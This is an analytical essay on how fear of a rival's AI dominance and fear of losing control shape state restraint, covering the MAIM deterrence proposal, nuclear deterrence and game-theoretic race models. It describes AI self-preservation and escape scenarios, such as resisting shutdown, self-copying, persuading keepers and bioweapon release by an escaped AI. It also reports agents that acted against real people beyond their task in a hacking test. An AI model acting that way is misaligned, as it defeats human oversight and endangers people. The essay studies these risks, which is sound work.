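# Fear of Rival Dominance and Fear of Losing Control as Grounds for AI Restraint

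## The two fears and the threat that both support

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but a growing number of companies say they intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Meta and Alibaba among them. Governments have reason to care who succeeds, because such a system could design weapons, break into computer networks and carry out research faster than any human institution, and it could quickly upset the balance of power between states.

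A state that watches a rival approach superintelligence may fear two outcomes. The *fear of rival dominance* is the fear that the rival will succeed and keep control of what it has built, in which case it could rule or coerce everyone else. The *fear of losing control* is the fear that the AI will escape all human control and harm everyone, including its makers, no matter who builds it. Each fear gives a state a motive to threaten the rival's project. Each might also contribute to *mutual restraint*, in which both rivals hold back from building superintelligence. But a state that wants to stop its rival may not be willing to stop itself, and the two fears differ in how willing they make it to do so.

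### Decisive advantage and loss of control

The fear of rival dominance depends on the idea of a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that no rival, even one with nuclear weapons, could resist its holder. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning of people who think such a lead is coming. They expect AI to eventually do most or all AI research. Progress then speeds up, and because the leader's better systems also do better research, even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses the same research capacity to develop weapons, until it can disarm its opponents cheaply and with little danger to itself.

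Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might destroy an enemy's infrastructure by cyberattack, but the enemy's nuclear missiles would still deter it from going further. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have removed that deterrent too, perhaps by tracking submarines and mobile launchers or by building a working missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in the full sense. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it is attainable, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

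The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international panel, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

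Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to losing control. Society may hand decisions to machines bit by bit until it can no longer take them back. Someone may deliberately release an AI without safeguards. Or an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does all AI research and each generation of systems builds the next, may move too fast for its safeguards. They imagine a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think that with today's safeguards, a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control.

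Recursive AI self-improvement matters most for relations between states because it is the most likely route to a decisive advantage. A government that starts it pursues dominance and risks losing control of the AI at the same time.

AI in late 2026 falls short of superintelligence but already does part of the work that a recursion would automate. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, that AI systems are increasingly capable of difficult, open-ended tasks and that developers use them to speed up AI research itself. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published the same day, the institute wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one of the institute's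 own tests of hacking ability, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task, and counts this as one of several such incidents across the sector. None of this amounts to loss of control in the sense above. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers judged that current capabilities were still insufficient for that, though they relied on the international safety report from February.

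### The MAIM proposal

To deter someone is to dissuade them with a threat. In *deterrence by denial*, the threat is that the attempt will fail, as with an attack on a fortress. In *deterrence by punishment*, the attempt may well succeed, but the threat is that the harm from retaliation will outweigh the gain, as with a nuclear arsenal aimed at the enemy's cities. In either case, the other side has to know roughly what the *red line* is, meaning the act that the threat aims to prevent and that triggers the response.

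In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this thinking to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. They called their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The United States and China are the obvious pair, but any state's project is at risk once a capable rival finds it intolerable.

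Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this stand-off and also argue that it will arise by default, once states realise that large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect. They prefer it to a voluntary moratorium, which they think would fail without verification because each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024, would also fail, because China would not wait for the result.

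*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the sabotage as an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or hackers might make chips fail a little more often, so that the finished system disappoints and nobody can say why. Training runs are unpredictable enough to hide a good deal of this. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Almost all of the ladder works by denial, since the saboteur aims to prevent a superintelligence from being built, and only the last step involves punishment.

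A state could try to escape the threat by putting its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect that hackers and disloyal insiders would remain just as dangerous. They would prefer rivals to agree to stay vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They also want data centres far from cities, an escalation ladder that all sides understand in advance, and inspections, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for dominance.

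The March paper sets a rather loose trigger, which is any "destabilizing" AI project. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) tightened it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in answer to critics who doubted that MAIM had a usable red line. They name the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation with full autonomy. If a rival state is running one, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted". Based on most projections, they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

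A state attacks *pre-emptively* when it believes that an enemy is about to strike. It wages *preventive war* when it sees no imminent strike but expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now than later. Governments find pre-emption much easier to justify. Proponents of MAIM have used both terms for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The abstract of the March paper uses "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of "preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual distinction, "preventive" is the better word, because a half-finished AI project is not an attack on anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, expect powerful states to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and they think that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of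 war.

### Either fear is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues base the threat on both fears. If a rival builds a very powerful AI, other states' survival is in danger either from the AI, if the rival loses control of it, or from the rival, if it keeps control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project without first working out which would happen. People who disagree about whether AI can be controlled could support the same threat.

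Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang follow the same pattern in the paper's closing list of dangers and remedies. They assign deterrence to only two dangers, "destabilizing superweapons" and loss of control over a recursion. They leave terrorism and rogue AI agents to measures against proliferation, and the slow erosion of human control to other domestic policies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) read the proposal the same way in *Against racing to AGI*, identifying the incentives for MAIM as the risks of advanced AI and the possibility that an opponent gains a decisive advantage.

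The dilemma assumes that the project would produce something extraordinary. Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over much human work without giving any state overwhelming power or endangering the species. Someone who holds that view has neither fear, and so has no reason to threaten anyone. Even a state that has these fears must act on a guess, because it has to strike before it knows the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a case in which an American project pulls ahead of China, stays under control and yields no superweapon, and Beijing still condemns it as a severe escalation.

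### Why the fears must still be told apart

Seen from outside, a rival's project looks equally unwelcome under either fear. The agreement goes no further than that.

The fear of rival dominance is a fear of a government, whose leaders can bargain, make promises and feel threatened in turn. The harm they would do with supreme power depends on what they want. Rivals may not trust their promises, however. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The fear of losing control is a fear of a machine that does not yet exist when states must decide, so there is nobody to bargain with and no record of conduct to study. The machine could also do harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues think the main worry is an AI that harms people as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by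 using up resources they need.

The two outcomes also harm different people. If one state gains a decisive advantage, its government wins and the rival government loses. The winner's own citizens may lose too. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A superintelligence that escapes control harms both the state that built it and its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that allies also have cause for alarm. Even an ally content to see its protector dominate the world would not want it to start a recursion.

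The two fears therefore give a state reason to oppose different projects. A state that fears only rival dominance objects to its rival's project because it belongs to the rival. Its own project is its best protection, and if the rival is catching up, the sensible response is to go faster. A state that fears losing control has reason, in principle, to oppose any superintelligence project, including its own. This is why *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, treats the harm from losing control as the key variable in whether a pause can serve a state's self-interest. In practice, a state may exempt itself by deciding that it is careful and its rival is reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close to this in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He argued that the United States should compete hard, partly because a comfortable lead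 would give it time to make its superintelligence safe.

The two fears would end under different conditions. The fear of rival dominance would fade if the rival fell behind, or if some arrangement kept either side from exploiting a lead. Neither change would prevent an uncontrollable machine, because the state that is behind could still build one. The fear of losing control would end if nobody built superintelligence, or if researchers found a reliable way to control it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, set a condition of this sort in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the signatories want a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will proceed "safely and controllably".

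Such a consensus would not reassure a state that feared its rival, and would probably make matters worse. Amadori and colleagues trace the split between those who expect dominance and those who expect extinction to one assumption about whether a superintelligence's operators can keep it under control. A breakthrough in control would therefore remove the danger of extinction but make the danger of dominance more credible, because the rival could be sure its AI would obey. Any lasting settlement has to address both dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the stand-off might eventually end with a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. The slow pace and caution are meant to keep the AI under control, while the supervision and sharing are meant to prevent any single government from owning it.

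## How bad it is to lose the race, and how bad to lose control

A state that fears both losing the race and losing control has to decide how much worse one is than the other. The worse it considers rule by a rival relative to extinction, the more risk of losing control it will accept in order to win. The comparison is difficult because losing the race could mean anything from permanent second place to foreign rule, and losing control could mean anything from a costly accident to human extinction.

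### What the loser of the race might suffer

In a mild defeat, the losing state stays independent but never catches up. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that, as long as nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people across most cognitive work.) For example, nobody would believe an American threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

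If deterrence failed, the winner could go much further. Goldstein and Salib imagine it demanding tribute from other countries or annexing large parts of the world. It might also remove a rival government. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power entirely or if the country stops being a great power.

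The worst outcome of losing the race is permanent foreign rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats a decisive advantage as one its holder could keep indefinitely. It uses the word "trampling" for using that advantage to end another country's existence, which may be what other governments fear most. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

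Losing the race is also worse the further behind the loser is. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one a single level behind. A large lead is also hard to keep, because a capable government can steal the leader's model. The paper rates AI companies in 2025 at two or three on a five-step scale of computer security. Only a company at step five could reliably keep out the best-resourced states.

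### Whether nuclear weapons would protect the loser

James Fearon argues that they would. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a weak state can therefore deter a strong one if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy by comparison, and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to coerce it into stopping its weapons programme. Before nuclear weapons, a country that size would have needed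 a powerful ally to deter the United States.

The winner of an AI race could undo this protection only by destroying the loser's nuclear forces in a single strike or by building a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps might fail, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack under real conditions, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also use decoys to make the strike harder. Hacking would not make it easy, because states can isolate their command systems from outside networks, and an attacker that disabled them anyway would gain only a pause in which to destroy the weapons.

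A defence would face similar trouble. Missiles can change course at random, and swarms of decoys can travel with them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that came by another route. A desperate state might smuggle small bombs into the winner's cities beforehand, or release underwater drones near the winner's ports.

Fearon applies the same reasoning to coercion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A side can outbid a richer rival if it cares more about the outcome. Threats against a nuclear state's vital interests therefore have limited force, however large the winner's economy grows. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory. He also makes an exception for an AI that could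 control minds at a distance.

Govind Pimpale, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), disagrees about the disarming strike. He thinks it has been out of reach because it costs too much, and that AI could lower the cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence has to spend ten times as much as the offence and loses the contest. Pimpale expects AI to automate much of the design, testing and paperwork that makes aerospace hardware expensive. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while the loser's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. By the mid-2030s the leader might be able to afford satellites that detect submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The loser could build more missiles, but each might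 cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it.

This is a good answer to Fearon's claims about hardware, but cheap hardware does not make an untested attack reliable, and interceptors in orbit cannot stop a bomb already in the harbour. The attack would also have to be nearly perfect. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts observe that destroying 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do unacceptable damage. China would have about 30 of its roughly 600 warheads left.

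Fearon's argument is weaker on timing. He expects a threatened state to adapt its forces, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An intelligence recursion might be over well before such a programme is complete.

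*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, concludes that a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it. China probably could, because it has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has almost no AI industry, so its economy and army might become obsolete until the state collapsed from within, as the Soviet Union did. The winner of the AI race could also make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war on its own, although the essay concedes that nobody can predict which demand a leader will fight over.

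Rendall and colleagues object to a different part of the chapter, where Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond human conception. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon's chapter partly answers this objection. If we may assume AI could have any power that physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on such AI immediately. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power.

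Fearon's argument is therefore strong on the risk that a well-armed state like China would be invaded in the first years after losing the race, but weaker on the risk of decades of decline and pressure. Governments may act before they find out what losing would bring. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends less on what a rival's AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do.

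### An irresistible advantage may still be costly to use

A winner that could conquer its rival might choose not to. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an *overwhelming* one, which its holder could also use while losing almost nothing itself.

The difference matters to the loser. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it could overthrow the Chinese government, but it might lose a few cities to surviving warheads. Doing so would also divert resources from its own rapid growth and give up the gains from trade, so it might well leave China alone. There is some precedent for this in the early Cold War, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly but did not set out to conquer the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute that restraint to ethical and political constraints.

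A loser could not rely on such restraint, though. As the winner's lead grew, conquest would become easier, and a decisive advantage might become an overwhelming one. Much would also depend on who had won. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a government that cares little about its civilians would attack with a smaller lead, because the threat of retaliation deters it less.

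### From recoverable accident to extinction

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Its three degrees are Deviation, Bounded loss of control and Strict loss of control. The *Playbook* derives them by plotting twelve scenarios from earlier literature on a graph, with economic damage as a proxy for severity.

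The British hacking test in which AI agents acted against real people was a relatively mild case, since people remained in charge afterwards. A worse accident might kill many people but still leave the survivors able to shut the system down and start again. The fear of losing control is about cases in which they could not. Rendall and colleagues explain why people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. It could hardly achieve any goal after being switched off, so it would have a strong reason to prevent that. It might copy itself across the internet, persuade its keepers to leave it running, or even offer its services to a foreign government.

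People could survive losing control and still never regain it. In the slow version that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, people end up living in an economy they no longer direct. In their most violent version, an escaped AI uses hacked robots to release several biological weapons at once and rebuilds the world's infrastructure for itself.

A slow loss of control resembles foreign rule in that people live on under an authority they did not choose and cannot remove. But foreign rulers are human, so they need food and breathable air as much as their subjects do, and they may moderate their aims or quarrel among themselves. An AI with goals of its own might not need the conditions that keep people alive.

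### A common scale

To compare these outcomes, suppose a safe win, in which a state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins and keeps control, is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much worse it is to come second than first. W is small if the loser falls only a little behind, and 1 if the loser ends up with nothing of value. An uncontrolled AI is worth −C, whoever built it. Let q be the chance that a project ends in loss of control.

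The value of mutual restraint, V, requires an assumption. If two equal rivals both hold back, neither dominates the other, and it is reasonable to place this halfway between winning and losing:

V = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − W) = 1 − W/2

On this assumption, each state would value mutual restraint as much as a fair coin toss that safely decided which of them would dominate. A state that valued its independence more than the chance to dominate would have a higher V.

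Now suppose that a government will certainly become subordinate to its rival if it holds back. If it goes ahead, it gets a safe win with probability 1 − q and an uncontrolled AI with probability q. Going ahead is worth

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−C) = 1 − q(1 + C)

Holding back is worth 1 − W. Going ahead is worth the same when the risk q equals W/(1 + C), so the government gains by going ahead at any lower risk. If mutual restraint is possible, holding back is worth 1 − W/2, and the break-even risk halves to W/(2(1 + C)).

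In the formula, the tolerable risk is W divided by 1 + C. W is how much worse subordination is than a safe win, and 1 + C is how much worse loss of control is than a safe win.

| Values | Break-even risk if the alternative is certain subordination | Break-even risk if the alternative is mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, C = 2 | 33% | 17% |
| W = 1, C = 9 | 10% | 5% |
| W = 0.3, C = 2 | 10% | 5% |
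| W = 0.3, C = 9 | 3% | 1.5% |

The choice of W matters as much as the choice of C. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models the race mathematically and assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, because the winner's AI gives it superiority in every field from research to war. In that model, W is about 1. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser keeps its independence, W might be closer to 0.3. The tolerable risk would then be 70% lower for the same estimate of how bad extinction would be.

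These figures assume that holding back removes the danger of losing control. In Tan's model, the danger remains because the rival's project can also fail, which makes racing more attractive.

### What "better dead than Red" assumes

Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" ranks subordination below extinction. On the scale above, this means W is greater than 1 + C, and a government with those values would accept any risk of losing control rather than submit. Hendrycks and colleagues read the slogan less literally, as the view that losing to an enemy is worse than *risking* nuclear war. They fear that similar thinking could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that states will race because they regard certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe.

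A government can hold this weaker view without preferring death to defeat. If W is 1, it can accept a 10% risk while believing that loss of control would be ten times as bad as subordination. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic bomb, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. If W is still 1, a government that applied Compton's limit to AI would have to consider loss of control more than 300,000 times as bad as subordination.

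Even the weaker view assumes that a state that refuses the gamble will certainly be conquered. If mutual restraint is possible, the tolerable risk halves. The slogan also implies that defeat is as permanent as death, but people who had lived under communist rule in Eastern Europe ended it after about forty years.

Those who think rule by a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction can reasonably reply that superintelligence might make recovery impossible. A government with obedient machines could watch everyone and would not need soldiers or officials who might one day refuse orders. *Against racing to AGI* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the free world's survival is at stake, and an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race, but they also consider the fear of enduring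 totalitarian rule reasonable. If such a regime lasted forever and made every life under it miserable, it might be about as bad as extinction.

Others think extinction would be much worse than losing the race. *Against racing to AGI* suggests in a footnote that it may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, though the paper's argument does not rely on this. Rendall and colleagues write that an escaped superintelligence could be "far worse" than losing the race or provoking a war. Extinction would kill the winner's people and everybody in neutral countries, and it would end any hope of later improvement. A foreign ruler might prove mild, or might find complete conquest too expensive. The view that extinction is much worse is more convincing for the United States and China, because their nuclear weapons make permanent foreign rule doubtful. A small country without such weapons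 has more to fear from a winner.

### Rulers and the people they rule

A ruling party may weigh losing the race against losing control differently from its population. Delaney's definition of disempowerment covers both the fall of the Chinese Communist Party and the end of China as a great power. Extinction would kill both leaders and citizens, but the party's fall would affect them differently. Its leaders would lose their positions and perhaps their lives. For ordinary citizens, it could be a catastrophe, a change of rulers or an improvement, depending on what came next.

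The leaders therefore have a larger W relative to 1 + C, so they will accept a larger risk. In a hypothetical example, leaders with a W and C of 1 would accept up to a 50% risk of losing control rather than submit, while citizens with a W of 0.3 and a C of 9 would accept only up to 3%. Fearon notes a similar imbalance in North Korea, where Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about ending his family's rule.

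Democracies have a version of the same problem. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving a decisive advantage, but he allows that hawks in Washington might prevail anyway. Citizens may also have less to gain from victory than their leaders do, since those who worry about what their own government would do with a superintelligence see a smaller difference between winning and losing.

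### How likely experts think loss of control is

Whether any of these break-even figures would restrain a government depends on its estimate of q. Rendall and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty percent thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI systems would exist by 2043.

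Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction, wording the question differently for different groups of respondents. The median answer was 5% when they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when they named human inability to control AI as the cause. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

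The respondents were judging the whole future of AI, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, while q is the risk from a particular project that goes ahead, so their answers don't estimate q directly. A rushed project would presumably be more dangerous than an average one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a full-speed recursion to end in loss of control by default, which would put q above every figure in the table.

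The survey's 10% is still a useful test case. If W is 1 and C is 9, a government that took 10% as its estimate of q would be at break-even when the alternative was certain subordination. If the alternative was mutual restraint, the risk would be twice what it should accept. A government that took the 5% answer would go ahead in the first case and be at break-even in the second. Two governments with the same values could therefore make opposite choices just because they listened to different experts.

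## How the payoffs change when catastrophe is shared

A government can use a break-even risk to decide what to do only if it knows what its rival will do. In a race, each side must guess the other's choice, and two governments that would both rather not race can still end up racing. Whether they do depends largely on how bad the shared catastrophe would be compared with the private loss of coming second.

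### Why a state may refuse a bargain that benefits both sides

Suppose an agreement would add 3 points to one country's strength and 5 points to its rival's. A country that judges the deal by its *absolute gains* accepts, because it becomes 3 points stronger, while one that judges it by its *relative gains* refuses, because its rival gains 2 points more. The refusal can be reasonable, since no authority stands above states to protect the weaker one, and the rival might later use its extra strength in a war.

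Political scientists spent years arguing about how much relative gains matter. Liberal institutionalists accepted that states have no common government but thought international institutions could still help them cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that they had misunderstood how this anarchy discourages cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters less when there are more competitors, and much less if the states' absolute interests do not already conflict.

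In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of confronting it, and Snidal offered a further proof that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. Powell's view is the most useful one for superintelligence. He held that even states that want only to prosper may worry about relative gains if a rival could turn its gains into a military threat. A race for superintelligence has two main competitors, and the prize may be the power to coerce the loser, so it's hard to think of a case where relative gains would matter more.

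*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts this concern into a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". In the example above, the deal is worth 3 − 5ψ, so the state refuses it if ψ is more than 0.6. The paper concludes that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which competition drives both sides to the lowest level of safety they can get away with. This conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for a catastrophe that strikes both sides. The paper omits that term because it treats defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a more distant one.

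If both sides lose 10 points in a shared catastrophe, the formula changes each state's security by −10 + 10ψ. When ψ is 0.5, the rival's loss offsets half of the state's own, and when ψ is 1, it offsets all of it, so the state would be indifferent to the extinction of both countries. Few governments can be that competitive, but a milder version of this attitude would still weaken the restraint that comes from fearing loss of control.

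### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Take two evenly matched states, each of which can race or pause. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled AI is worth −C. Let W be 1, so that the loser ends up with nothing. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. A racing project that wins has a 15% chance of ending in loss of control, while a pausing project has none. These figures come from the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

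In the first case, C is 0, so an uncontrolled AI is no worse than defeat. The numbers are the payoffs to the state choosing between the rows. Its rival faces the same table.

| C = 0 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Racing has the higher payoff in both columns, so both states race and get 0.43 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure that the other would keep its own.

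Now let C be 5, which makes an uncontrolled AI much worse than defeat.

| C = 5 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When catastrophe is shared, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. It still races if its rival races, because a lone pause would leave it with most of the danger and little chance of winning. This is a *trust game*, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but races if it expects the other to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, or *Nash equilibria*, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

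At a C of 10, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| C = 10 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| Race | −0.53 | −1.08 |

If the rival races, both options are terrible, but pausing is slightly less so because the state stays in the contest with a safe project and keeps an 18% chance of winning and preventing the disaster. Pausing therefore doesn't require either side to trust the other.

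Pausing alone is a mistake in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, so we cannot tell from the usual objection to a pause which game the states are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the trust game, however, a joint pause would hold. To rule out a joint pause, the institute would have to show that the United States would gain by racing even if China had really stopped.

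The game remains a trust game even if states are moderately concerned about relative gains. When the rivalry coefficient ψ is applied to the table for a C of 5, a state would again gain by racing against a pausing rival only if ψ were above about 0.45. It would have to value two points of harm to its rival almost as much as one point of benefit to itself. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when absolute interests already favour cooperation.

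### Models with a mild catastrophe

The best-known early model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), by the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to apply. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8, for example, has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

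A successful AI is worth 1 to its builder, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the level of "enmity". Enmity therefore corresponds to W, and C is 0. Suppose that two teams with maximum enmity know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that capability can affect who wins as much as safety can. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is halved, the chance falls to zero. If enmity stays at its maximum and there are five teams, it rises to 80%.

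The model's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capability exactly. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. More openness between rivals therefore does not necessarily make a race safer, although this result concerns openness about how close a rival is, not about whether it has stopped.

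Because Armstrong and colleagues set disaster at 0 and limit enmity to 1, no outcome in their model can be worse than total defeat. They mention but do not model teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph. They also leave out teams that would much rather lose than see an uncontrolled AI, a preference that can turn the race into a trust game.

### The two thresholds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* extends the older model by letting C take any value above zero and by having states choose only between racing and pausing, instead of fine-tuning their safety. The capability gap between the states, Δ, determines who is likely to win. The other variables are W, C and σ, a measure of uncertainty.

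If both sides make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is the constant 2.718. At a gap of 0 this gives 50%. Racing raises a state's effective capability by the same amount as the risk it runs. Writing q for the 15% risk, a state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 on it. With σ at 0.1, that lifts an equal competitor's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

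A state's expected payoff is then

(its chance of winning) × [(1 − its q) − (its q) × C]
+ (the rival's chance of winning) × [(1 − the rival's q) × (1 − W) − (the rival's q) × C]

where a pausing state's q is 0. Only the winner's precautions matter, since the race stops once one side has built superintelligence.

Each state has two thresholds. Above its *cooperation threshold*, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above its *unilateral threshold*, it pauses even if its rival races. With R for the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and B for q/σ, the thresholds are

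Cooperation: C = (W/q) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1

Unilateral: C = ((1 − q)W/q) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1

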